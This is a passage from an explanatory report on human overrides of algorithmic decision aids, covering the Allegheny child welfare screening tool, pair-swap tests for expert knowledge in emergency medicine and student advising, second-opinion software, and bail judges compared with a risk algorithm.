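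| | Difference from seniors before the score is added in | Rise per point of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | – | 0.78 points |
| Juniors | −9.95 points | 1.09 points |
| Temps | −3.18 points | 0.71 points |

When a senior and a junior take calls about similar referrals, the senior's is more likely to result in an investigation. The gap in percentage points is 9.95 − 0.31 × score, which is about 9.6 points at a score of 1 and 3.8 at a score of 20. The gap would reach zero only at a score of 32, and the highest score is 20, so a sentence in the paper saying that juniors investigate more than seniors must be a mistake. Moving from the lowest score to the highest raises the chance of an investigation by about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors.

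The overall screen-in rate was 42%, so these gaps are large enough to matter to families. But the difference in tracking is small and uncertain. The estimate of 0.31 has a standard error of 0.14, giving a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.59. It draws on thousands of referrals but compares only 11 people with 16, so a few unusual screeners in either group could have changed it.

All screeners' decisions also tracked the score more closely over time. For referrals about Black and white children, each additional point of the score went with a rise in the investigation rate of 0.57 percentage points while the fault was present and 1.89 after the county fixed it. The repair may have caused part of the increase, since a correct score agrees better with what a screener reads in the records, but Version 2 had also arrived two months earlier. Juniors joined during the study, so more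 of their referrals probably come from the later months. The regression allows the overall rate of investigation to vary by month, but not the effect of the score. If the share of referrals made after the repair were about 23 percentage points higher for juniors than for seniors, that alone could produce a difference of 0.3 between their slopes. Estimating both slopes separately before and after the repair would show how much of the difference remains.

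Temps tracked the score significantly less than juniors did and about as much as seniors, although most temps had handled few referrals. This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people track the score less as they gain experience, because temps should then have tracked it most closely. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may rely more on their own judgement, while temps may not see the score often enough to get used to it, but they could not test this.

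Screeners' decisions can also track the score without being influenced by it, as the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues showed. Screeners and the Allegheny tool draw on many of the same facts, as the admissions officers and their models did. Without the controls, each extra point on the score goes with a rise of 1.84 points for seniors, more than twice the figure in the table. The controls can't remove all of the overlap, because the tool uses benefit and court records that the regression leaves out and the screeners can look up. The steeper line for juniors may therefore mean that they rely more on the score, or that the way they weigh a family's records is closer to the model's.

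### Who corrected the wrong scores

The software fault provides a way to tell these apart. If juniors had been relying on the score instead of reading the records, an understated score should have misled them more than it misled seniors.

Cheng and Chouldechova had both the shown and corrected scores for 14,475 referrals up to July 2018. Among referrals with the same shown score and similar recorded characteristics, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the shown score was too low than when it was correct, and about 4 points less likely when it was too high.

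The next table shows the same comparison by experience, leaving out the referrals with a mandatory flag.

| | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | +13.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Juniors | +14.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Temps | +14.0 points | −1.5 points |

The three figures for scores that were too low are almost identical (p = 0.91 for a difference between them), and none of the figures for scores that were too high differs significantly from zero. The standard errors imply that the juniors' adjustment for a score that was too low was at most about 6 points larger or 4 points smaller than the seniors'. Screeners don't seem to have needed experience from before the tool to make this kind of correction.

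Junior screeners can see a family's previous referrals in ClientView as easily as senior screeners can. The juniors' steeper line may therefore come from giving more weight to recorded history, both in the database and in the score, while seniors give more weight to what they hear on the call. This is a guess, because the county's data don't record what callers said.

Seniors showed a hint of an advantage only in the 1,494 referrals with a mandatory flag. When the score was too high, referrals taken by seniors were 5.2 percentage points less likely to lead to an investigation, while those taken by juniors and temps showed no such drop. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may be better at persuading a supervisor that a family doesn't need a visit. But the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.24), so the evidence for an advantage is weak.

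### Knowledge, strictness or harder cases

Cheng and Chouldechova's results describe patterns in screeners' decisions but don't show whether those decisions were good. At a score of 3, a referral is about 9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation if a senior screener takes the call. The extra investigations might find children in danger whom a junior screener would have missed, or they might burden families needlessly. The results also don't show whether screeners were right to stay close to the score, which is good practice when the score is right and there is nothing else to know, but bad practice when the screener has learned something important.

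Seniors investigated a larger share of families than juniors at every score, and greater knowledge of the families may explain only part of the difference. Seniors may learn more from calls because they ask better questions and recognise more in the answers. A better-informed screener would find a few low-scoring families who need a visit and a few high-scoring families who don't, like the one whose father was in jail. If knowledge were the only difference, seniors would therefore investigate more of the low-scoring families than juniors do and fewer of the high-scoring ones, so the two lines would cross. Extra knowledge could explain why the gap narrows as scores rise, but not why seniors remain almost 4 points higher at a score of 20, unless calls reveal hidden dangers far more often than they provide reassurance.

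Senior screeners may simply need less evidence than juniors before sending someone to investigate, which would raise their investigation rate at every risk score. They may consider a missed case worse than juniors do, or they may have kept habits from before the tool was introduced. According to the county's review, screeners in that period sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dropped one in four of the highest-risk ones. A senior who had partly kept those habits would investigate more low-scoring families than a junior and follow the score less closely, without knowing anything more about the families.

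Strictness alone doesn't explain why the gap narrows, though. Old habits are also a poor explanation for decisions at the top of the scale, because experienced screeners who had kept them would screen out more high-scoring families than juniors do.

The third possibility is that supervisors give seniors harder cases, as they say they sometimes do. This explanation doesn't require the screeners themselves to differ. The average score shown was 13.3 for seniors and 13.0 for both juniors and temps, so supervisors weren't assigning cases by score. But a caller's vague account of something frightening could make a referral complex without affecting the score. If seniors receive more of these referrals, they will investigate more often at any given score. The score will also be less informative about the family, so their decisions will follow it less closely. Case assignment could therefore account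 for both differences between seniors and juniors, and Cheng and Chouldechova say they can't rule it out.

At a score of 13, the raw gap between seniors and juniors is 12 points. It falls to 4.4 points after controlling for the month and the supervisor, and is 5.9 points with all the controls. More than half of the raw gap is therefore associated with when a call arrived and who was supervising. Because supervisors make the final decision, the remaining gap may still partly reflect their greater willingness to accept a senior's recommendation.

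Of the three explanations, superior knowledge has the least direct support. Senior screeners were no better than junior ones at correcting for scores that were too low, and their extra investigations don't follow the pattern that knowledge alone would produce. But the scores were wrong because information from the records was missing, and experience may help more with getting information from callers. Nobody has tested that with these data. Strictness and harder cases both fit the evidence reasonably well, and both may contribute. Assigning calls to screeners at random would rule out harder cases as an explanation. Distinguishing strictness from knowledge would also require evidence about what happened to the children.

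Cheng and Chouldechova recommend that agencies preserve institutional knowledge when they introduce such tools. This is a sensible precaution, but their results don't show that senior workers' knowledge improved decisions.

### Race

Black people make up about 13% of the county's population, but about 40% of referrals after the tool's introduction involved a Black child. Overrides can widen or narrow such differences. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) concluded in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial gap than the staff who used it did. (Hao-Fei Cheng is not the Lingwei Cheng who worked with Chouldechova.) The county then sent the team better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities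 in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The simulation assumes that the county would investigate every child whom the tool placed in the high-risk group. That is 58% of the total, more than staff actually investigated, and the additional investigations might explain part of the simulation's larger gap. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* avoids this weakness by holding the number of investigations constant. If the county had then followed the tool alone, it would have investigated 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of the rest, a gap of 15 points. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, which is still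 a smaller gap, at 9 points.

The claim that staff reduced the tool's disparity therefore held up with new data and a different method, but a claim about accuracy did not. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, judged by the outcome the tool predicts. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the records show which is more accurate. They also object to judging staff by the outcome the tool predicts, because staff are trying to decide something else.

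Cheng and Chouldechova seem to have reached a different conclusion, finding that race was not significantly associated with the decision. At the same displayed score, referrals involving a Black child were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation while the fault was present. But the fault had understated scores more often for Black families and overstated them more often for white families. Once the researchers allowed for the type of error, the difference fell to 0.2 points. After the repair, the difference was 5.5 points at the same score and 0.7 points with all the controls.

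The two papers measure different things. Stapleton and colleagues compare the overall rates for Black and white children, where the gap is clear. Cheng and Chouldechova ask whether staff treat two referrals alike when the scores are the same and the recorded details are similar. If Black families more often face the kinds of allegation that usually lead to a visit, staff could treat similar referrals alike and still investigate Black families more often. Their decisions could also show a smaller gap than the tool alone would produce, because staff consider facts other than the score.

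The choice of controls affects the answer to Cheng and Chouldechova's question. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* controlled for the corrected score, the month, the screener and the type of allegation, but not for details such as the number and ages of the people involved. It found that a referral with a Black child had about 1.5 times the odds of investigation, both before and after the tool was introduced. Adding more controls can also hide unfairness. If teachers or neighbours are quicker to report a Black family for the same behaviour, the number of allegations partly reflects that unequal treatment, and comparing only referrals with the same number can hide it.

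Results conflict on whether introducing the tool reduced the gap. In the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the gap was 9 points both before and after. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of an evaluation that the county commissioned, reports that racial differences in outcomes fell after the county introduced the tool and the accompanying policy changes. It also cites another analysis in which the gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals shrank from 10.6 points to 1.8. The study that found no change stopped at December 2017, whereas some of the county's later figures come from 2019 and 2020, under a third version of the tool. The policy changes may have contributed as much to the later improvement as the tool's score did.

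Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant difference between seniors, juniors and temps in how race was related to their decisions, either before or after the repair.

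## Statistical tests for knowledge the model lacks

Few organisations have an accident like Allegheny's software fault to learn from, but many record each case's details, the staff's decision and the outcome. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that uses such records to find out whether people draw on contextual knowledge. An analyst accounts for everything in the model's inputs, then checks whether a person's judgement still helps to predict the outcome.

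In symbols, the hypothesis under test is:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

- Y is the outcome, such as whether a patient needed urgent treatment.
- Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the person's prediction of that outcome, or a decision that amounts to a prediction, such as sending the patient home.
- X is the full set of inputs available to the model.
- ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".
- H₀ is the null hypothesis, the claim that the researcher tries to reject.

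Under H₀, therefore, the person's judgement carries no information about the outcome among cases with the same X. If the data contradict this, and the judgement did not itself affect the outcome, the person must have used relevant information that is missing from X. Alur and colleagues call this information U. The researcher doesn't have to know what U is, or choose an algorithm to compare with the person. If H₀ is false, no algorithm trained on X can fully reproduce what the person knows.

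A simulation in the same paper shows that comparing accuracy would not answer this question. The outcome is X plus U plus random noise. The algorithm has only X but uses it perfectly. The person has both X and U, but she notices only whether each is above or below zero, and she adds random errors of her own. Her average squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, and even the best possible rescaling of her answers only reduces it to 1.92. Yet the test detected her extra knowledge in 94% of the simulated data sets. When the researchers added U to the inputs, so that she no longer knew anything extra, the test wrongly reported extra knowledge in only 3%.

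### Swapping judgements within pairs

The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical inputs, or inputs as close as possible.
2. Calculate the person's total error on those cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two judgements, so that each case receives the judgement the person made about the other. Then recalculate the error.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and count how often the shuffled judgements do at least as well as the real ones.

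If the person used only the model's inputs, X, plus whim or inconsistency, then chance determined which of two cases with the same X received which judgement. Shuffling her judgements among such cases should increase her error about as often as it reduces it. If her real judgements are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled versions, she was distinguishing between cases with the same X.

Suppose a doctor sees five pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have identical inputs, but only one later needs urgent treatment. In every pair, the doctor admits that patient and sends the other home. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or not swap her decisions within the pairs. Any swap would send home a patient who needed treatment and admit one who didn't, so her actual decisions beat the other 31 arrangements, and p is 1/32, or about 0.03. If she had got one pair wrong, six of the 32 arrangements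 would have done at least as well, so p would be 0.19 and the result would be inconclusive.

(The published procedure draws arrangements at random and settles ties by tossing a coin, so its p-values differ a little from a full count like this one.)

The test is well suited to studying overrides because a decision aid gives the same recommendation for two cases with the same inputs. A doctor who decides the two cases differently has therefore followed the aid once and overridden it once. If the outcomes also differ, the aid was wrong about exactly one of the cases. The doctor's decisions match the outcomes only if she overrode the aid in the case it got wrong, which is a corrective override.

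A doctor can't pass the test by being cautious, because swapping leaves the number of admissions unchanged. It also doesn't matter how much worse one kind of error is than the other, since each swap adds or removes one missed patient together with one needless admission. These properties would be useful in Allegheny, where senior screeners' higher investigation rate could reflect either knowledge or strictness.

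The test could still give a misleading result if it pools several people and some of them get harder cases. For example, supervisors might pass the more alarming calls to a strict screener and the rest to a lenient one. The families the strict screener investigates would then turn out worse than the identical-looking families her colleague drops, even if neither screener noticed anything herself. An analyst could avoid this by pairing only cases that the same person handled, though that would leave far fewer pairs.

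### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who arrived with bleeding in the digestive tract at the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit, and a standard aid for this is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. It runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or has fainted during this illness. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return with bleeding in that time.

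| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with bad outcomes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than three of the four simple rules. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. They scored low on this measure of accuracy partly because they chose to admit more patients for fear of sending home someone who would then bleed to death.

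The researchers then matched patients on the nine inputs and ran the test with increasing numbers of pairs. A pair affects the result only if the doctors admitted exactly one of the two patients and exactly one had a bad outcome.

| Pairs used | Right way round | Wrong way round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
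| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The last row includes 265 pairs that did not match exactly, but in the tests with up to 1,000 pairs, the two patients in every pair had the same nine inputs. So the doctors had useful information that the score's inputs don't include, even though a simple cutoff on the score produced more correct decisions than they did. They admitted too many people overall, but when they sent home only one of two patients with the same inputs, they usually chose the right one.

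This is strong evidence that the knowledge existed, but weak evidence about how often it mattered. Only 44 of the 1,000 exact pairs affected the result, largely because the doctors discharged so few patients. Alur and colleagues also didn't establish whether each doctor had consulted the score before deciding on admission, so the study can't show how doctors respond when they see a recommendation.

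The test doesn't identify what the doctors knew, either. One possibility is that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include these drugs, and a patient's electronic record may not list them, but a doctor can ask. Another possibility is rounding. The score converts haemoglobin, for instance, to a six-point scale, so two patients with the same inputs may have had different laboratory results, which the doctor could read. To check this, the researchers matched patients again on the original measurements. No two patients were identical on these, but the closest 1,000 pairs were very similar, and the doctors got 36 the right way round and 6 the wrong way round. Rounding therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result. But the nine inputs omit even the patient's age, and a model with more of the medical record might learn much of what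 the doctors knew.

The outcome measure also favours the doctors in one respect. Patients can have an urgent procedure in hospital only if they are admitted, so admission may help produce the outcome that appears to justify it. This is related to the selective labels problem. Alur and colleagues think the effect is limited because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. They also counted discharged patients who came back, but couldn't identify those who went to a different hospital system.

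### False alarms and missed knowledge

The test depends on good matching. If one patient in a pair has slightly worse blood results than the other, the doctor is slightly more likely to admit her and she is slightly more likely to do badly. The doctor will then tend to rank the two patients correctly using only the recorded results. In one simulation, the outcomes depended on three inputs, and the expert based predictions on those inputs alone. When the researchers forced all 500 cases into 250 pairs, the test wrongly found extra knowledge every time.

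They also proved an upper limit on the rate of such false alarms for a researcher who rejects H₀ at the usual 5% threshold:

false alarms ≤ 0.05 + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

L is the number of pairs and K the number of shuffles. The test assumes that the two possible arrangements of each pair are equally likely under H₀, and ε is the largest error in that assumption for any pair. If ε is zero, the bracket is zero. With 100 pairs, 1,000 shuffles and an ε of 0.001, which means an arrangement's true chance is 50.1% instead of 50%, the limit rises to about 15%. The actual rate could be much lower, but nobody can calculate ε from the data without further assumptions. The researcher has to judge whether the two cases in each pair are similar enough, and this gets harder as she adds inputs, because fewer cases have a close match.

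The test misses real knowledge when there are too few pairs. Alur and colleagues simulated pairs in which exactly one case had the outcome and the expert had to pick it. With 1,200 cases, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in 60% of pairs. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right in about 75% of pairs for the test to have the same chance. Real data are less informative than these simulations, since fewer than one pair in twenty affected the result in the hospital records.

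If a department tests both veterans and newcomers and only the veterans pass, the newcomers may know just as much but have handled too few cases for the test to detect it. A better comparison is the share of informative pairs that each group orders correctly, with its margin of error. Alur and colleagues did not divide the emergency doctors by experience.

### Finding the cases where judgement helps

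Even a clear pass doesn't show a hospital which patients need a doctor's judgement. Alur and colleagues (2024) grouped 2,893 of the same patients so that everyone in a group had identical inputs. This produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. If each group were tested separately at the 5% level, about 33 would appear significant by chance. Grouping patients by their score makes the groups bigger, but then a doctor may seem to add something only because the score makes poor use of its inputs.

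Their solution is to group cases that no model of a chosen type can tell apart. The researcher first picks a class of models that the organisation could realistically use, F. A group of cases S is "indistinguishable" if, for every model f in that class:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Cov is covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. The formula means that, within the group, none of the models' predictions has more than a trivial relationship with the outcome. A group that meets this condition can include patients with different inputs. An algorithm can divide all the cases into such groups, and computer scientists call the resulting division a multicalibrated partition.

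The organisation then checks whether the person's judgement is related to the outcome within each group. If it is, a simple regression turns the judgement into a prediction; otherwise, the regression predicts the group's average. Alur and colleagues proved that in every group this method has a lower squared error than any model in the class, by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and outcome, less a small allowance for α.

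Suppose half the patients in a group have bad outcomes and doctors admit half the group. Of those admitted, 70% have bad outcomes, compared with 30% of those sent home. No model in the class can improve on predicting 50% for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 70% for those the doctors would admit and 30% for the rest lowers the error to 0.21. The covariance between admission and bad outcomes is 0.1, and four times its square equals the 0.04 reduction in error.

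For the bleeding patients, the chosen class was decision trees that ask at most three yes-or-no questions about the nine inputs and the score. The algorithm produced seven groups. In a separate set of 724 patients, doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within groups, most usefully in one. The doctors had admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their judgement there added nothing to a rule that did the same.

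These results support a weaker claim than the pair-swap test does. A doctor may add something here because she knows a fact that isn't among the inputs, or because she combines the inputs in a way that a three-question tree can't. A more complex model could combine the inputs as she does, but it would still lack the missing fact.

The overall gain was also small. Using the doctors' decisions in all seven groups lowered the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, but a patient-by-patient comparison would be more sensitive because both figures come from the same 724 patients.

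A hospital might gain more by deciding when to ask for a doctor's judgement. For each of the seven groups, it could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Under one of these, doctors decide only for the group where their judgement is most useful, and the other 86% of decisions are automated.

| | Doctors decide every case | Doctors decide one group |
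|---|---|---|
| Patients with bad outcomes admitted | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Other patients admitted needlessly | 77.0% | 53.6% |

If 42% of the 724 patients had bad outcomes, as in the full data, the policy would avoid about 98 needless admissions and send home about seven more patients who needed care. Alur and colleagues warn against using it, because under clinical guidelines a rule should catch at least 99% of such patients. They also compared the policies and measured their performance on the same 724 patients, and the best-looking of 2,187 policies will usually do somewhat worse on new patients. Still, the calculation shows how an organisation could allow overrides only where people's judgement has proved informative. It would have to identify those cases for its particular staff, since experienced doctors may add something for a group of patients that new doctors do not.

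### Advisors who change the outcome

A student advisor's knowledge is much harder to detect than an emergency doctor's, because the advisor's decision is an attempt to change what happens, while the doctor's is roughly a prediction. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the pair-swap test to a programme at Georgia State University in which software showed advisors an estimate of each student's academic risk.

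The programme had already done well in a randomised trial of 1,037 students who entered in 2016. After four years, students in the programme had completed six more credits on average than the control group, and their grade average was 0.16 points higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. But the trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it couldn't separate the advisors' contribution from the software's. Of the eleven institutions that took part, only Georgia State found significant benefits, and its advisors had unusually few students each, about 150.

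Five advisors logged 5,269 meetings over four years. After each one, they ticked what they had done on a list of 20 interventions, such as telling the student to see an instructor or correct her schedule. They also wrote 1,888 comments. Schechtman and colleagues removed students with missing data, which left 3,507 meetings with 424 students.

An advisor's action is "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions. It must help the student, the advisor must have chosen it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it must help more because of that information. In one real case, a student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the advisor built a schedule with classrooms close together. That schedule would have done little for most other students.

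Records of inputs, actions and outcomes can't establish that all three conditions hold. The researchers proved this by constructing two imaginary worlds that produce the same records. The table applies their construction to 800 students for whom the algorithm has identical inputs.

| | Advisor acts, student succeeds | Advisor acts, student fails | Advisor doesn't act, student fails |
|---|---|---|---|
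| **World 1:** 400 students with a hidden problem | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| **World 1:** 400 students without it | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **World 1:** total | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| **World 2:** total | 500 | 100 | 200 |

In World 1, the advisor recognises the hidden problem and helps everyone who has it. Her help always works for them, but it works only half the time for the others she happens to help. In World 2, there is no hidden problem. The advisor picks 600 students at random, and her help works for five in six of them. Both worlds produce exactly the same totals, so an analyst who has only the totals can't tell them apart, even with more data of the same kind. The analyst would need to record the hidden problem, run an experiment or make further assumptions.

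World 2 would also pass the pair-swap test. The advisor knows nothing about individual students, but her actions are related to success because they cause it. When the test is applied to actions, passing is therefore close to a minimum requirement for expert targeting and far from proof of it. Schechtman and colleagues show that a pass guarantees only that some actions affected outcomes, that hidden information influenced some actions, or both.

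Good forecasts are higher for students who do better, but a good advisor may focus her help on students who are about to fail. Those students may still do worse than average even if her help benefits them. The researchers therefore tested each intervention for links with both better and worse results.

| Intervention | Linked with | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | Higher grades | 0.040 |
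| Telling the student to make an appointment | Lower grades | 0.040 |
| Correcting the schedule | Lower grades | 0.050 |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | Lower grades | 0.050 |
| Recommending a schedule | Enrolling the next term | 0.040 |

These five of the 20 interventions passed, two of them with p-values only just under the 0.05 threshold. The p-values allow for testing 20 interventions in two directions. No intervention from students' first year passed when the outcome was enrolment or graduation four years later.

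The five interventions made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that advisors recorded, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds may have been expertly targeted. That figure greatly overstates expertise because it counts every use of an intervention that passed, including schedule recommendations, which advisors gave to most students by default.

The choice of X is a more serious weakness, because the test can mistake any information the analyst leaves out of X for knowledge the algorithm lacked. Schechtman and colleagues did not have the software's past predictions or details of its model. They matched students on the semester and on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as high school grades, test scores and family finances, but not on college grades from earlier terms. If an advisor warned a student about her progress because she had failed two courses last spring, the advisor would appear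 to have knowledge the algorithm lacked, even though the university's database contained those grades.

The comments give a better idea of what the advisors knew. One student had no permanent home, and another was at college mainly because of pressure from their father. One advisor let a student postpone a maths course until the summer, while another persuaded a student who just wanted a break from maths to take it on time. This kind of information would be hard to put into a model's inputs in advance.

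But a database could easily record many of the reasons. When advisors explained why they had told a student to make an appointment, about two-thirds of the reasons coded were low engagement, usually that the student had missed an appointment or hadn't made one. Some links with outcomes may also have nothing to do with targeting. Students who ask for help with next term's schedule mostly plan to enrol next term already, which could explain why recommending a schedule passed the test.

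The study pooled data from the five advisors to get a large enough sample, so it can't show whether the more experienced ones targeted their help better. One advisor ticked only ten of the 20 boxes in four years, even when the comments described other interventions. Leaving out that advisor's students gave similar results.

### Asking the person most likely to disagree

If colleagues notice different things, an organisation could use those differences before making a decision. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, proposed software that would find the expert most likely to disagree with the AI about a case and suggest asking her for a second opinion. Both methods they tried need a record of experts' past assessments.

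One method trains a separate model to imitate each expert. If the AI's answer is yes, the software picks the expert whose model gives the lowest probability of yes. This is simple, but each expert must have judged enough cases to train a model.

The other method uses a single model trained on everyone's assessments. It estimates how the model's prediction for the new case would change if one expert's past assessments counted slightly more. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that an image is good enough for diagnosis. Giving more weight to Dr A's past ratings would raise this to 61%, while doing the same for Dr B's would lower it to 58%. The software would suggest Dr B, whose ratings move the prediction towards the opposite answer. If no expert's ratings do this, it needn't suggest anyone.

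The researchers tested both methods on 98 images of the cervix whose quality six physicians had rated independently. The physicians disagreed with one another on 66% of the images. On those, the second method found someone who disagreed with the AI 72% of the time, compared with 64% for separate models. There were only about 65 such images, so the difference is about five cases. The second method also spread its requests more evenly among the physicians, which would matter in a clinic where one doctor can't review everything.

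Finding a dissenter is only useful if she is often right, and the experiment did not measure how often dissenters were right. A physician who rates nearly every image as poor would be easy to identify as a dissenter whenever the AI rated one as good. De-Arteaga and colleagues also did not test whether second opinions improved decisions. An organisation with outcome data could first use the pair-swap test to check whether a frequent dissenter's disagreements tend to occur when the AI is wrong.

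Both methods also predict disagreement from the inputs the AI already has. They can find a colleague who habitually weighs those inputs differently, such as a radiologist who worries more about faint shadows, but not predict that a screener will disagree because a caller is about to tell her that the child's father is in jail.

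## Judging overrides by what happened afterwards

A colleague who often disagrees with an aid is worth consulting only if she is often right. In court, later outcomes can show whether a judge was right to override an algorithm only if she released the defendant. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before his trial, but the judge detains him because she expects him to flee. Nobody will learn whether she was right, because he has no chance to flee while detained. If she instead releases someone the algorithm would have detained, anyone can check how he behaved.

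An analyst can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge chose whom to detain and may have correctly picked the riskier ones. Assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant doesn't settle the question either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied both assumptions to the records of 62 bail judges. They found that 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if every detained defendant would have behaved well, and that none did if every detained defendant would have behaved badly.

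The researchers used the court's rota to narrow this down. The court sits day and night, and judges rotate through the shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is largely chance. The judges therefore see comparable defendants, but their release rates range from about 70% to over 95%. The lenient judges' records show what happens when people whom a strict judge would have detained are released.

For example, suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Another releases 90%, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. A line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if an algorithm released all low-scoring defendants. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through all 62 judges' results for a series of score cutoffs. At the lower scores,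 at least one judge usually released everyone, so the estimates required little extrapolation.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, and the data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and the other for a new arrest. The highest score for a new arrest led to a recommendation to detain, in about 16% of cases. The report also contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address, and any warning from the pretrial services officer. Judges generally decided from this report. The hearing that followed was by video, usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely included a question from the judge. The researchers therefore had most of the information the judges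 had, which is unusual in this field.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

A judge who detains more people may see less misconduct among those she releases without being any better at spotting risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

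Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 128 of them (16%) commit misconduct. If releasing the 800 with the lowest scores would have led to 104 cases (13%), her discretion added three percentage points to the misconduct rate. A judge who wanted a stricter cutoff but agreed with the algorithm's ranking would have released the same 800 people as the algorithm, so the difference reflects only disagreement about who is risky. The Allegheny records don't allow strictness to be separated from knowledge in this way. The pair-swap test is also unaffected by strictness, but it doesn't measure how much a person's judgement improves or worsens outcomes overall.

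On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and 10%, or about six judges, did better. Angelova and colleagues' 2025 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same split. The standard error is about six points, so the share who did better could be between almost none and about a fifth.

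The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This estimate deserves more caution. About 16% of released defendants committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the detained ones would have had a rate of about 9%, which would mean the judges were detaining the safer people. That could be true, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. At the top of its 95% confidence interval, the rate for detained defendants would be about 21%, and the judges would on average have done better than chance.

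The share of judges who did worse than chance also depends heavily on the method. It falls to 41% if the researchers don't adjust for when a case arrived, and rises to 92% if they fit a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The share who did worse than the algorithm stays between 87% and 98% under the same changes.

### What separated the judges

Years of experience didn't predict which judges did better. Judges with more than the median experience were 0.7 percentage points more likely to be in the better group, with a margin of error of about 23 points either way. Seniority is therefore a poor way to choose whom to trust with overrides, though with only 62 judges in the study, a moderate effect is still possible.

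A judge's sex, race, political party, law degree and past work as a prosecutor didn't predict whether she was in the better group either, and neither did how often she overrode the algorithm. Judges who had been police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the better group. This was the only significant result among eight characteristics, and it was no longer significant when the researchers considered them together.

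The researchers defined the "better" group loosely because the data were too noisy to identify individual judges reliably. They classed a judge as "high-skill" if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse would still qualify. Even so, the group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' was 3.5 points above it. The differences also lasted when the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who was predicted from the first half to be one point worse than the algorithm was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second.

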